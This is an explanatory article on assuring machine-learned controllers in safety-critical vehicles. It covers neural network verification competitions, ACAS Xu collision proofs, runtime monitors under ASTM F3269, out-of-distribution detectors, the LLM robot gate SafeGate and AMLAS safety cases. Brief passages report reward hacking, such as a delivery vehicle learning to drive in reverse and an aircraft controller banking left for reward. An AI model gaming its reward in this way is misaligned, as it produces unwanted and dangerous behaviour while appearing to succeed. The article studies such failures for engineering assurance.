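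Reluplex, published in 2017, was the first solver of its type designed for deep neural networks, according to Christensen and colleagues. Such a solver searches for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. To prove a property, engineers ask the solver for an input that satisfies the opposite of the property. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the property holds. Otherwise it returns a counterexample.

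Reluplex's developers wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. The third, for example, requires a turn when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, some took days, and others never finished. Christensen and colleagues add that the computation required grows exponentially with network size.

Those checks are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a version with 186 checks, covering four properties on all 45 networks and six properties on one network each. Three tools completed all 186 checks within the 116-second limit for each. The property held in 139 checks and failed in 47.

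A failed check means that some input makes one network break a written rule. It doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide, because the next advisory, a second later, may correct the mistake. Because each check considers only one advisory, a network could also satisfy all ten properties and still guide the aircraft into a collision through a series of individually acceptable turns.

### ACAS Xu in a closed loop

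To rule out collisions, analysts have to account for how both aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability analysis to prove that the open-source program HCAS and its vertical counterpart are safe. These proofs don't apply to the ACAS Xu networks themselves.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied those networks by working backwards from collisions. They defined a collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into small cells and calculated, for each cell and each possible command, where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. Then they ran the networks on those earlier states, with positions, speeds and headings rounded to a grid. If the networks would have given a different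 command, that path was impossible. Otherwise, they went back another second.

A path was harmless if it ended because no earlier state was possible. If it instead went back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system isn't yet active, the rounded system could start from a permitted position and end in a collision. The method only requires running the networks, so it works for any architecture, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs.

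Bak and Tran couldn't prove the rounded system safe over its full range of speeds. They made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original, unrounded system also led to a collision. In these encounters, the sensors were perfect, the own aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Collisions under such favourable assumptions are stronger evidence of danger, although the same assumptions would weaken a proof of safety. With tighter limits on the own aircraft's speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe. The networks come from an early prototype, so neither result applies directly to the system that manufacturers would install.

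Tools that verify closed loops still handle mostly small controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 problems. In the vertical collision avoidance problem, each of the nine networks has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In a cruise-control problem, the tools check whether a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down. The safe distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

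The starting conditions in that problem are narrow. The following car starts between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and the car ahead between 32 and 32.2. A proof for these ranges doesn't cover a car that starts at 35, and it covers only the first five seconds. To cover an ordinary drive, analysts would have to join many such proofs or find a forward invariant set.

### How large a network can the tools handle?

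The competition on single outputs has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear limits like those in the braking example with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. Its results on seven sets show how much the difficulty varies:

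| Problem | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
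| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Safe-set certificates for control | 1,000 to 4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In 2023 Bensalem and colleagues described robustness proofs as limited by either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that could change. The VGG-16 result goes beyond that, since some of its checks let all 150,528 input values change at once. But size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, and their designers had already made them small to help the tools, yet 77 checks remained undecided. The transformers use more complicated operations than simple neurons do.

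The share of undecided checks also depends on which problems the organisers choose. For the classifiers trained to be provably robust, they deliberately included many checks that had previously taken a long time. When they ran α,β-CROWN on all 60,000 checks for the same six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, only 5 per cent timed out.

The results on those networks are less encouraging. One classifier for small images labels 83.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, the tool proved that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255. Another network, designed to withstand changes of up to 8/255, is correct on 57.2 per cent, with a proof for 35.5 per cent. Both networks are too inaccurate for a carmaker whose classifier must recognise 99 per cent of road signs, however good the proofs are.

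The last row of the table concerns forward invariance. The networks include the control policy, a model of the vehicle's movement and a learned description of the safe set, and the tool has to check every permitted state. Three tools decided all 12 cases, but the networks have at most 4,000 parameters and the systems at most six state variables. The largest network with a proof about single outputs is more than 30,000 times bigger than any of these networks.

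An authority would also have to trust the tools. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, including those that α,β-CROWN left undecided. The organisers accept such an answer unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of this set had removed most pictures with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal faulty tools. ACT may well be right, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other problems. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

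Some answers labelled "proved" don't come from proofs. SobolBox, for example, samples outputs and searches for extremes, then reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Vibecheck, which came second overall and received no penalties, was built mostly by an AI coding assistant over two months. Even with that record, an authority would still want a proof that it could check without trusting the tool or the assistant.

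Another gap arises because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules removed this tolerance for the inputs and specified the software that calculates the outputs. For an aircraft, the proof would have to hold under the rounding on its own processor.

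### Do coverage measures find dangerous errors?

When developers can't prove that a controller is safe, they rely on testing and need to judge whether they have tested enough. Code coverage is of little use, since a single image can exercise all of the network's code. Researchers have therefore proposed measures based on neurons. The simplest is the share of neurons that at least one test activates, meaning that it pushes their output above some threshold. Stricter versions divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and require a test in every section. Others adapt modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) and look for pairs of tests in which a change in one neuron changes a neuron in the next layer.

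Suppose training had gone wrong in the braking network and produced y = h₁ − 3h₂. Three tests switch both neurons on and off, so they achieve full coverage on the simple measure, yet none of them makes the car accelerate:

| Speed x₁ | Closeness x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At full speed with an obstacle at closeness 0.4, h₁ is 1.4 and h₂ is 0.6. The output is −0.4, so the car accelerates towards the obstacle. A stricter measure would catch this fault, because any test that pushes h₂ into the top tenth of its range makes the car accelerate. But in a network with thousands of neurons, tests can take each neuron through every section of its range without ever producing the dangerous combination of values.

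Bensalem and colleagues explain why the analogy with code is weak. A variable in a program usually represents something, such as a speed, but a neuron has no clear meaning of its own, and a layer doesn't correspond to a statement. They warn that coverage may therefore be uncorrelated with the property being tested. They support this with an argument rather than an experiment, but developers still need to show that higher coverage finds more of the dangerous errors. Developers can still use inactive neurons as clues to where tests are missing.

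Searching directly for a violation is more promising. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to breaking the property. It found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. But one set of problems contains counterexamples that its designers hid from this kind of search. SuperSimple found none of those, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no dangerous input exists.

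### Staying inside a set, or acceptable risk

Control engineers and certifiers use "safe" differently. According to *Science of Safe AI*, control engineers have traditionally meant forward invariance, a guarantee that the system stays inside a safe set "under nominal conditions". Certifiers call a system safe if its risk is acceptable in the conditions it will actually meet. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. They also thought it was then impossible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check. Somebody therefore has to decide which set represents acceptable risk.

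A simple controller can meet the first definition and fail the second. Suppose a learned controller brakes a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d metres and speed v metres per second. On a dry road the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/16 metres to stop. The safe set contains every state with at least that much room:

d ≥ v²/16

If the car brakes at rate b, its spare distance, d − v²/16, changes at a rate of v(b/8 − 1). Under full braking b is 8 and the rate is zero, so the spare distance stops shrinking. To prove that the car always stops in time, engineers therefore only have to prove that the network commands full braking whenever the spare distance is zero. This is an input-output property with two inputs, which current tools can easily verify. A controller that updates ten times a second needs a slightly wider margin, because the car moves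 between updates.

At 20 metres per second the controller may wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away. It can then cause a crash in any of three ways:

| What was wrong | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The set | A car follows 20 metres behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react | The driver travels 30 metres before braking, and hits the first car |
| The vehicle model | The road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared | The car needs 40 metres, and hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second |
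| The perception | The camera reports 25 metres when the true distance is 20 | The car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second |

The mathematics is correct in all three cases. In the first, the car never leaves the safe set, but the definition of that set omits the traffic behind the car. In the second, the equations describe a different road from the one the car is driving on. In the third, the estimated state stays in the set while the real car leaves it.

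Published verification problems have the same weak points. Bak and Tran's unsafe set ends at 500 feet, so two aircraft passing 501 feet apart counts as safe. An aviation authority might grade that encounter as a significant loss of safety margin. In the closed-loop competition, one of the four tools treats every controller as if it reacted continuously, although the problems specify update intervals, such as 0.1 seconds for the cruise control.

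Perception is the hardest part of the system to include in verification. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers joined the controller to a second network that generates a picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, and nine tools decided all 60 checks. But the checks cover only pictures the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway with reflections.

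A certifier can still use a proof of invariance, provided that somebody estimates how often its assumptions fail. If the proof rules out a collision whenever the set, the model and the perception are right, then:

P(collision) ≤ P(at least one assumption fails)

Suppose that once in 100,000 hours, the camera misjudges a distance badly enough to matter. Then the proof can't support a claim of a collision rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, however rigorous it is. The true rate may be lower, since many such mistakes happen when no obstacle is near. To show this, the developer needs data from real roads, and rare events are difficult to measure.

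The two definitions can also conflict in the other direction. An aeroplane may be certifiable even though a combination of failures could take it outside any safe set, if that combination is improbable enough. A control engineer couldn't call any such set invariant. A runtime monitor that enforces a safe set depends on the same set, vehicle model and perception as the proof.

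## Can a runtime monitor carry the safety claim?

Testing cannot support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and proofs about closed loops cover only small controllers. Runtime assurance reduces what engineers have to establish about the learned component. They add a simple monitor and backup, both developed by conventional methods, and the backup takes over before the learned component can do harm. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the simplex architecture, proposed by control engineers in 1998, in which a simple, trustworthy controller backs up a more capable one.

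### The parts and their names

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) supplies the usual terms. ASTM is an American standards body, and engineers know the document by its number, F3269. The current edition, F3269-21, replaced one from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. The committee wrote it for uncrewed aircraft but allows for wider use. The terms also fit a car that brakes for obstacles:

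| ASTM's term | Meaning | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | The function that lacks conventional assurance | The learned driving controller |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use them | Rejects a measured distance that jumps by 50 metres in a tenth of a second |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the vehicle or both | Compares the distance ahead with the stopping distance |
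| Recovery function | A trusted alternative that keeps the system safe | Full braking |
| Switch | Passes on exactly one source of commands | Connects the brakes to the controller or the backup |
| Predefined bounds | Limits that the system must never cross | Contact with the obstacle |
| Trigger threshold | An earlier limit at which the backup takes over | The distance at which the backup has to act |

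Every part except the complex function needs conventional assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, explain that these parts must meet the assurance level the function itself would require. If the function is critical enough for level A, the monitor, switch and backup must all meet level A.

The complex function can be a person. ASTM's main example is a ground collision avoidance system, and the US Air Force has fitted a version to its F-16s. The pilot flies the aircraft until a collision with the ground is imminent. An autopilot then pulls up and returns control once the flight path is clear of the terrain. The monitor doesn't need to determine whether the pilot is disoriented or unconscious.

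### The last moment to brake

Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. The backup can brake at rate b, but only after a delay T. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole sequence from sensor input to completed recovery. T might therefore total 0.5 seconds, with 0.1 seconds between checks, 0.1 to process the measurement, 0.05 to switch and 0.25 for the brakes to build up pressure.

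The learned controller is still in charge during the delay. A cautious designer assumes that it accelerates at the highest rate the car allows, a. The car then needs this much room:

D = vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)² / 2b

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed. The monitor has to switch while the obstacle is still at least D metres away. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

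| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Dry road (b = 8 m/s²), constant speed during the delay | 35 m |
| Dry road, acceleration of 3 m/s² during the delay | 39 m |
| Wet road (b = 5 m/s²), same acceleration | 57 m |
| Wet road, same acceleration, and a sensor that may overestimate distance by 5 m | 62 m |

On the dry road, if the obstacle is 60 metres away and the car holds its speed, the monitor can wait about one second. If it waits 0.2 seconds longer, the car may hit the obstacle at 8 metres per second.

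A larger threshold is safer in this calculation, but it makes the backup intervene more often. Suppose the learned controller brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and aims to stop one metre from the obstacle. On the dry road, the vehicle would cross the threshold 6.6 metres from the obstacle, at about 21 km/h, and the backup would brake hard at the end of every ordinary stop. Aiming to stop two metres away avoids the problem. ASTM therefore recommends that designers set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent "chattering", the rapid switching of control between the learned function and the backup.

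Uber's test car in Tempe had a conventional backup of roughly this kind, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

### Two modest claims in place of one extreme claim

The architecture can make a very low accident rate testable. Suppose the learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such command in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the accident rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. A developer who tested only the whole vehicle would need about 30 million accident-free hours to support that figure. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 hours without a dangerous command and 30,000 successful interventions, which engineers can stage on a track or in a simulator.

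The saving depends on independence. In a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) warn that a monitor and a learned sensor can fail together if they rely on similar input data. If a fraction β of dangerous commands has a cause that also disables the monitor, and the monitor otherwise fails with probability m, the accident rate is:

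dangerous commands per hour × [β + (1 − β)m]

If β is just 1 per cent, perhaps because low sun blinds a camera that both use, the rate rises from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵. Making the monitor's software more reliable would hardly lower this rate, but giving the monitor its own radar would lower it much more.

It is also hard to show that β is small. Staged interventions test only the shared causes that someone thought to include, and real dangerous commands should be too rare to provide 30,000 examples. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a recall of 90 per cent, would have a recall of 99.1 per cent. But they point out that all five may miss an object that was absent from their training data. Rain is less of a problem because it tends to cause inconsistent errors, which the system can notice.

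EASA limits the credit that a developer can claim for a monitor. Its 2024 concept paper accepts output monitoring with a traditional backup when the developer can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability. The paper may also require the backup to be independent of the learned constituent. But a monitor can't make up for an incomplete safety assessment, so the developer still has to work out what the learned function could do to the aircraft.

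### A backup that lists every mistake

The Safety Net that Christensen and colleagues built for collision avoidance is an unusual case of runtime assurance because its developers know in advance every mistake the network will make. The backup is a stored list of those mistakes.

Christensen and colleagues also built a Safety Net for VCAS, the vertical counterpart of HCAS, whose nine advisories include climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Its nine networks gave the correct advisory at 97.77 per cent of about 36.5 million grid points. The roughly 800,000 exceptions take up 221 of the system's 223 megabytes. The system fits on a current flight computer, but a plain list of the correct advisory at every grid point, stored at one byte each, would need only about 35 megabytes. The team estimates that storing the exceptions more compactly would reduce the Safety Net to about 20 megabytes,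 and the networks would then save space compared with the list.

Training the networks to identify only the best advisory, rather than to reproduce the scores of all nine, shortened the list at least tenfold in the typical case. The networks' design did not affect correctness at the grid points, and even the worst network would pass, with a longer list. The safety claim therefore depends entirely on the original table and the list, and the network is used to save memory.

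This is also why the method doesn't extend to most learned functions, which have no table of correct answers to compress. Even for collision avoidance, the guarantee covers only the grid points. Between them, the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points, while the Safety Net uses the nearest point. Christensen and colleagues also warn against treating their file sizes as estimates for a certified system, whose tables would be far larger.

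### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

When nobody can list the mistakes, a monitor can check for conditions in which mistakes are likely. Torens and Gupta (2025) give altitude, lighting, rain, fog and a geographical boundary as possible limits of the operational design domain. Conventional instruments can check most of these. For example, a light sensor can detect that it is too dark for a drone's camera without using a neural network.

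It is harder to detect an input that is within every listed limit but unlike the training data. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. In one method that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, the network produces a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, along with its prediction P. During training, the program mixes the prediction with the correct answer T before it measures the error:

adjusted prediction = cP + (1 − c)T

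A low c brings the adjusted prediction closer to the correct answer, so training produces low values where the network tends to be wrong. A separate penalty prevents c from being low everywhere. The value of c isn't a probability, so developers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and repeat the tests whenever they change the model.

Another method makes altered copies of an input, mostly by changing the features that influenced the answer, and counts how many get the same label as the original. If 60 out of 100 do, the confidence is 0.6. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this useful for finding unstable answers but unsuitable for finding unfamiliar inputs. A network that misclassified a row of greenhouses as a runway might make the same mistake on all 100 copies, which would give a confidence of 1.0.

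Researchers often set the threshold of such a detector so that it accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. At that threshold, the detector rejects 5 per cent of familiar inputs, so if it checked ten camera images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Most alarms would also be false. If one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 per cent of those, 100,000 scenes produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

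In Patel and Jung's lidar tests, uncertainty thresholds strict enough to keep wrong detections to 1 per cent in a new driving condition also rejected most of the correct ones. A driving system could use an uncertainty score to slow down or rely more on another sensor, but it couldn't make an emergency stop at every alarm.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A network may handle an unfamiliar lorry correctly but miss an ordinary pedestrian. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm when the network missed the pedestrian.

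### Contracts for a robot that takes orders

A robot controlled by a language model has a much wider range of actions than a car's brakes, so its developers can't write one switching rule for all of them. Obi and colleagues (2026) instead generate rules for each command. Their system, SafeGate, uses a language model to list the hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the user. It matches each hazard to a template written by the researchers. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it, or request more information from a person.

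An authorised command comes with a safety contract. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", the contract might contain:

- an invariant, which must hold throughout, such as the lid staying on the cup
- a guard, which must hold before a particular action, such as the daughter sitting down before the robot hands over the cup
- an abort condition, which stops the robot at once, such as someone stepping into the path of its arm

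SafeGate checks the whole plan against the contract before the robot moves, and checks each action again as it happens. Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate's authorisation decisions with those of two language models used alone and two earlier systems that check plans against rules.

| System | Safe commands authorised, out of 83 | Unsafe commands authorised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 |
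| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 |

SafeGate has the best combination of results. But by the rule of three, no failures in 100 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, and that bound applies only to commands like those in the test. SafeGate also asked for more information on only 28 per cent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4o alone. In a further test in simulated homes, it blocked all 30 tasks, but all were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same. The trials of the contracts on a real robot produced only qualitative results.

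SafeGate's rules are fixed, but they act on a list of hazards from a language model. If the model lists no hazards and no missing information, SafeGate authorises the command by default. A developer relying on SafeGate for safety would have to show how often the model misses a hazard, which is the kind of question the architecture was meant to avoid.

### When the backup is itself dangerous

A monitor is useful only if a safe alternative exists at the moment of switching. ASTM defines the coverage of the whole arrangement as the states in which at least one recovery function works and at least one monitor works:

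coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Here each R is the set of states in which one recovery function is safe, and each M is the set in which one monitor can detect misbehaviour. Designers may not use the system outside this coverage. Suppose a drone can fly home if it has a satellite signal, or open a parachute if it is at least 30 metres up. At 20 metres with a signal, it is covered. If a building then blocks the signal, the drone is no longer covered, even though it is still in its permitted airspace. The designer has to plan for losing the signal, for example by keeping the drone above 30 metres wherever tall buildings could block the signal.

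Cars have a simpler last resort, the minimal-risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that the car reaches when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car needs to perceive its surroundings to get there, and failed perception may be the reason it is stopping. For a car that has lost all its sensors, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an "eyes closed" strategy of slowing down and stopping within the space that other vehicles can't yet have reached.

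Stopping can also create hazards, such as rear-end collisions and stationary robotaxis that block emergency crews. Suppose a learned controller would cause one collision per million kilometres, and a monitor prevents 95 per cent of them. If the monitor also makes the car brake hard without reason once every 10,000 kilometres, and 1 per cent of those stops lead to a rear-end collision, it causes one new collision per million kilometres. The total is then 1.05 collisions per million kilometres, slightly more than without the monitor. The new collisions may be less severe, so the monitor might still reduce the risk, but the developer has to include them when calculating it.

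SafeGate also responds to a broken contract by stopping the robot, and it then rejects every further action. That is probably safe for a robot crossing an empty room. But a robot that stops while holding hot coffee over a child can't put the cup down or pull its arm back.

### What happens to the definitions

For the ground collision system, engineers need a terrain map, the aircraft's position and speed, and a manoeuvre that works, but they don't have to define a wrong output. Similarly, if the learned controller fails to brake, the braking monitor reacts the same way whether the cause was a coding mistake, a gap in the training data or a performance limit, so the safety claim doesn't depend on which of these counts as a fault. With just a rule against left turns in a head-on encounter, a monitor could even have caught the aircraft in Smith and colleagues' example, which banked left because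 that action earned the most reward.

In cases like these, the architecture removes the need to define a fault in the learned component. But this works only if engineers can express the hazard in a few physical quantities, measure those quantities without the learned component, and provide a backup that is safe wherever it might take over. They still have to choose the bounds. ASTM defines a safe state only as one "within acceptable limits", so the designer has to decide whether those limits allow for the car behind.

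Other hazards depend on what objects in the scene mean. To prevent a car from driving past a stop sign half covered in snow, a monitor needs data showing that the sign is there. A map would provide this for permanent signs but not for one a road crew put up that morning. A monitor that recognised signs with its own camera and neural network would sometimes miss them too, and engineers would again have to decide whether each miss was a fault, an expected error or a performance limit.

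If a monitor must meet the assurance level required of the function it monitors, a learned monitor for a level A function would have to meet level A. EASA's initial position excludes learned components from that level, which would rule out learned monitors for the most critical functions. Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the monitors in their example because it could make the monitors' behaviour unverifiable.

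## How does a safety case argue for a system that learned its behaviour?

A runtime monitor, a set of test results and a proof about a small network each support only part of the claim that a vehicle is safe. Developers combine this evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), regulations for nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases.

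### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support.

SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system, is a useful example. Its radar detects an object in the car's path, and a neural network decides from a camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built it for a simulator and warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. Suppose a carmaker ignored the warning and wrote this fragment of a safety case:

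| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | Collisions with pedestrians are acceptably rare. |
| Argument | The car avoids a collision if it brakes in time. |
| Claim 2 | The car brakes in time for nearly every pedestrian in its path. |
| Argument | The car brakes once the detector reports a pedestrian, and a few scattered misses cause little delay. |
| Claim 3 | On real roads, the detector misses a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7 per cent of images. |
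| **Argument, not fully supported** | **The people in the test images are like the people the car will meet.** |
| Evidence | In 10,000 images that the developers had not used, the detector missed the pedestrian in 500. |

The 7 per cent limit comes from SMIRK, but the test result is invented. A miss rate of 5 per cent in 10,000 images would normally be good evidence that the system meets that limit. But SMIRK's verification images show only three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Another 90,000 images of the same three would hardly help, because none would show a person in a wheelchair or under an umbrella. The carmaker could test with many real people, or restrict claim 3 to the simulator, but then claim 3 wouldn't support claim 2, which is about a real car.

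Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and justifications. The carmaker could use an assumption symbol to state that the test images resemble real people, which would make an assessor more likely to question it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Much current practice comes from AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS has since supported guidance for defence, healthcare and cars, including ISO/PAS 8800.

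| Stage | What the developer does | Example for a car |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides what the component must do for the system to be safe, whatever technology it uses | Identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away |
| 2. Requirements | Turns this into measurable performance and robustness | Detect people with at least 93 per cent accuracy, in any pose |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then collects data | Label each pedestrian's position at the point nearest the road |
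| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, records the reasons for each decision and selects a model | Find that bright sunlight causes more errors, and collect more sunny images |
| 5. Verification | Has an independent team test the model or prove properties of it | Test fog, rain and ice in combination |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model, tests the whole system and monitors the assumptions | Return control to the driver when it gets too dark |

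At the end of each stage, developers fill in an argument pattern, a diagram with standard claims and blanks for the details of their system. The pattern for data has one claim that the data requirements are sufficient and another that the data meet them. An assessor can therefore accept that the data meet the requirements and still object that the requirements leave something out.

The completeness requirement can be very demanding. Hawkins and colleagues consider a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. If a systematic check found no images of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, the developer would have to explain why this gap is acceptable.

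Developers don't see the verification data while they build the model. Hawkins and colleagues warn that developers who saw it could produce a model that handles those particular examples but not the wider class of failures they represent. The verification team deliberately collects difficult cases, so the error rate on its data isn't an estimate of the error rate in service.

The numbers in Stage 2 are harder to justify. Hawkins and colleagues use 93 per cent accuracy as an example of a requirement. Borg and colleagues adopted the same figure for SMIRK, then checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests. Such tests can show that a detector reaches 93 per cent, but not that this makes collisions acceptably rare. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics among the method's open questions.

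AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. York has since published SACE, an eight-stage method for a complete autonomous system in its environment. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as the level above AMLAS. A developer who used only AMLAS could have a sound argument for a car's pedestrian detector but would still need to argue that the car should be driving on a given road.

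### A version for reinforcement learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where developers can inspect a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the component generates its own examples as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AMLAS's three datasets with plans for training, internal tests and verification. The data requirements now apply to the simulator, which is accurate if it reproduces real physics and complete if it covers the operating environment. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) made a similar change to its guidance on autonomous systems, where an objective that referred to training, test and verification data now refers to training inputs.

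A component can earn a high reward through behaviour that its developers didn't want, which is called reward hacking, so a high reward isn't evidence of safety. Imrie and colleagues suggest that a delivery vehicle might learn to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous for some loads. Their version of AMLAS therefore tests the behaviour directly and records sequences of actions that lead to a failure, since a single action may look harmless.

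They demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones:

| | Requirement | Internal tests, 1,000 random starts | Verification, 500 random starts | Verification, 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
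| Missions with a collision | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the internal tests but missed two of its targets when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to Stage 3. The developers hadn't planned such a test, which is a good reason to have a separate verification team.

The results are less conclusive than they appear in the table. A success rate of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials is consistent with a true rate of about 57 to 63 per cent, so the internal tests didn't establish that the vehicle reaches 60. Similarly, 57.6 per cent in 250 trials doesn't establish that it falls short. The requirement on unsafe zones sets a limit for each mission, but the tests measured an average, which could be 15.9 steps even if many missions exceed 20. The team also checked a mathematical model of the vehicle. The codes for reaching the goal and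 hitting the obstacle are mixed up in the printed formulas for that check, so one formula requires a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions, but the reported results suggest that the team ran the check it intended.

### Testing the claims on the road

A developer who follows UL 4600 has to define acceptable risk and choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that test whether the claims in the safety case hold in service. Unlike ordinary accident statistics, each indicator is tied to a particular claim and can show that the claim is false before anyone is hurt.

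SMIRK's requirements, for instance, cover only upright pedestrians. Suppose a carmaker with the same restriction argues that its cars will meet a person sitting or lying in the road no more than once per million kilometres. The fleet drives 5 million kilometres in a month, and staff who review the recordings find 20 such encounters. Even if every driver braked in time, the encounter rate is four times what the carmaker claimed. If the acceptable collision rate were one per 100 million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive for 20 months before even one collision would be expected at that rate.

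Paterson and colleagues describe a similar approach for an uncrewed aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi. Denney and Pai derived indicators for the network and defined recovery actions for the aircraft to take when it violates a requirement.

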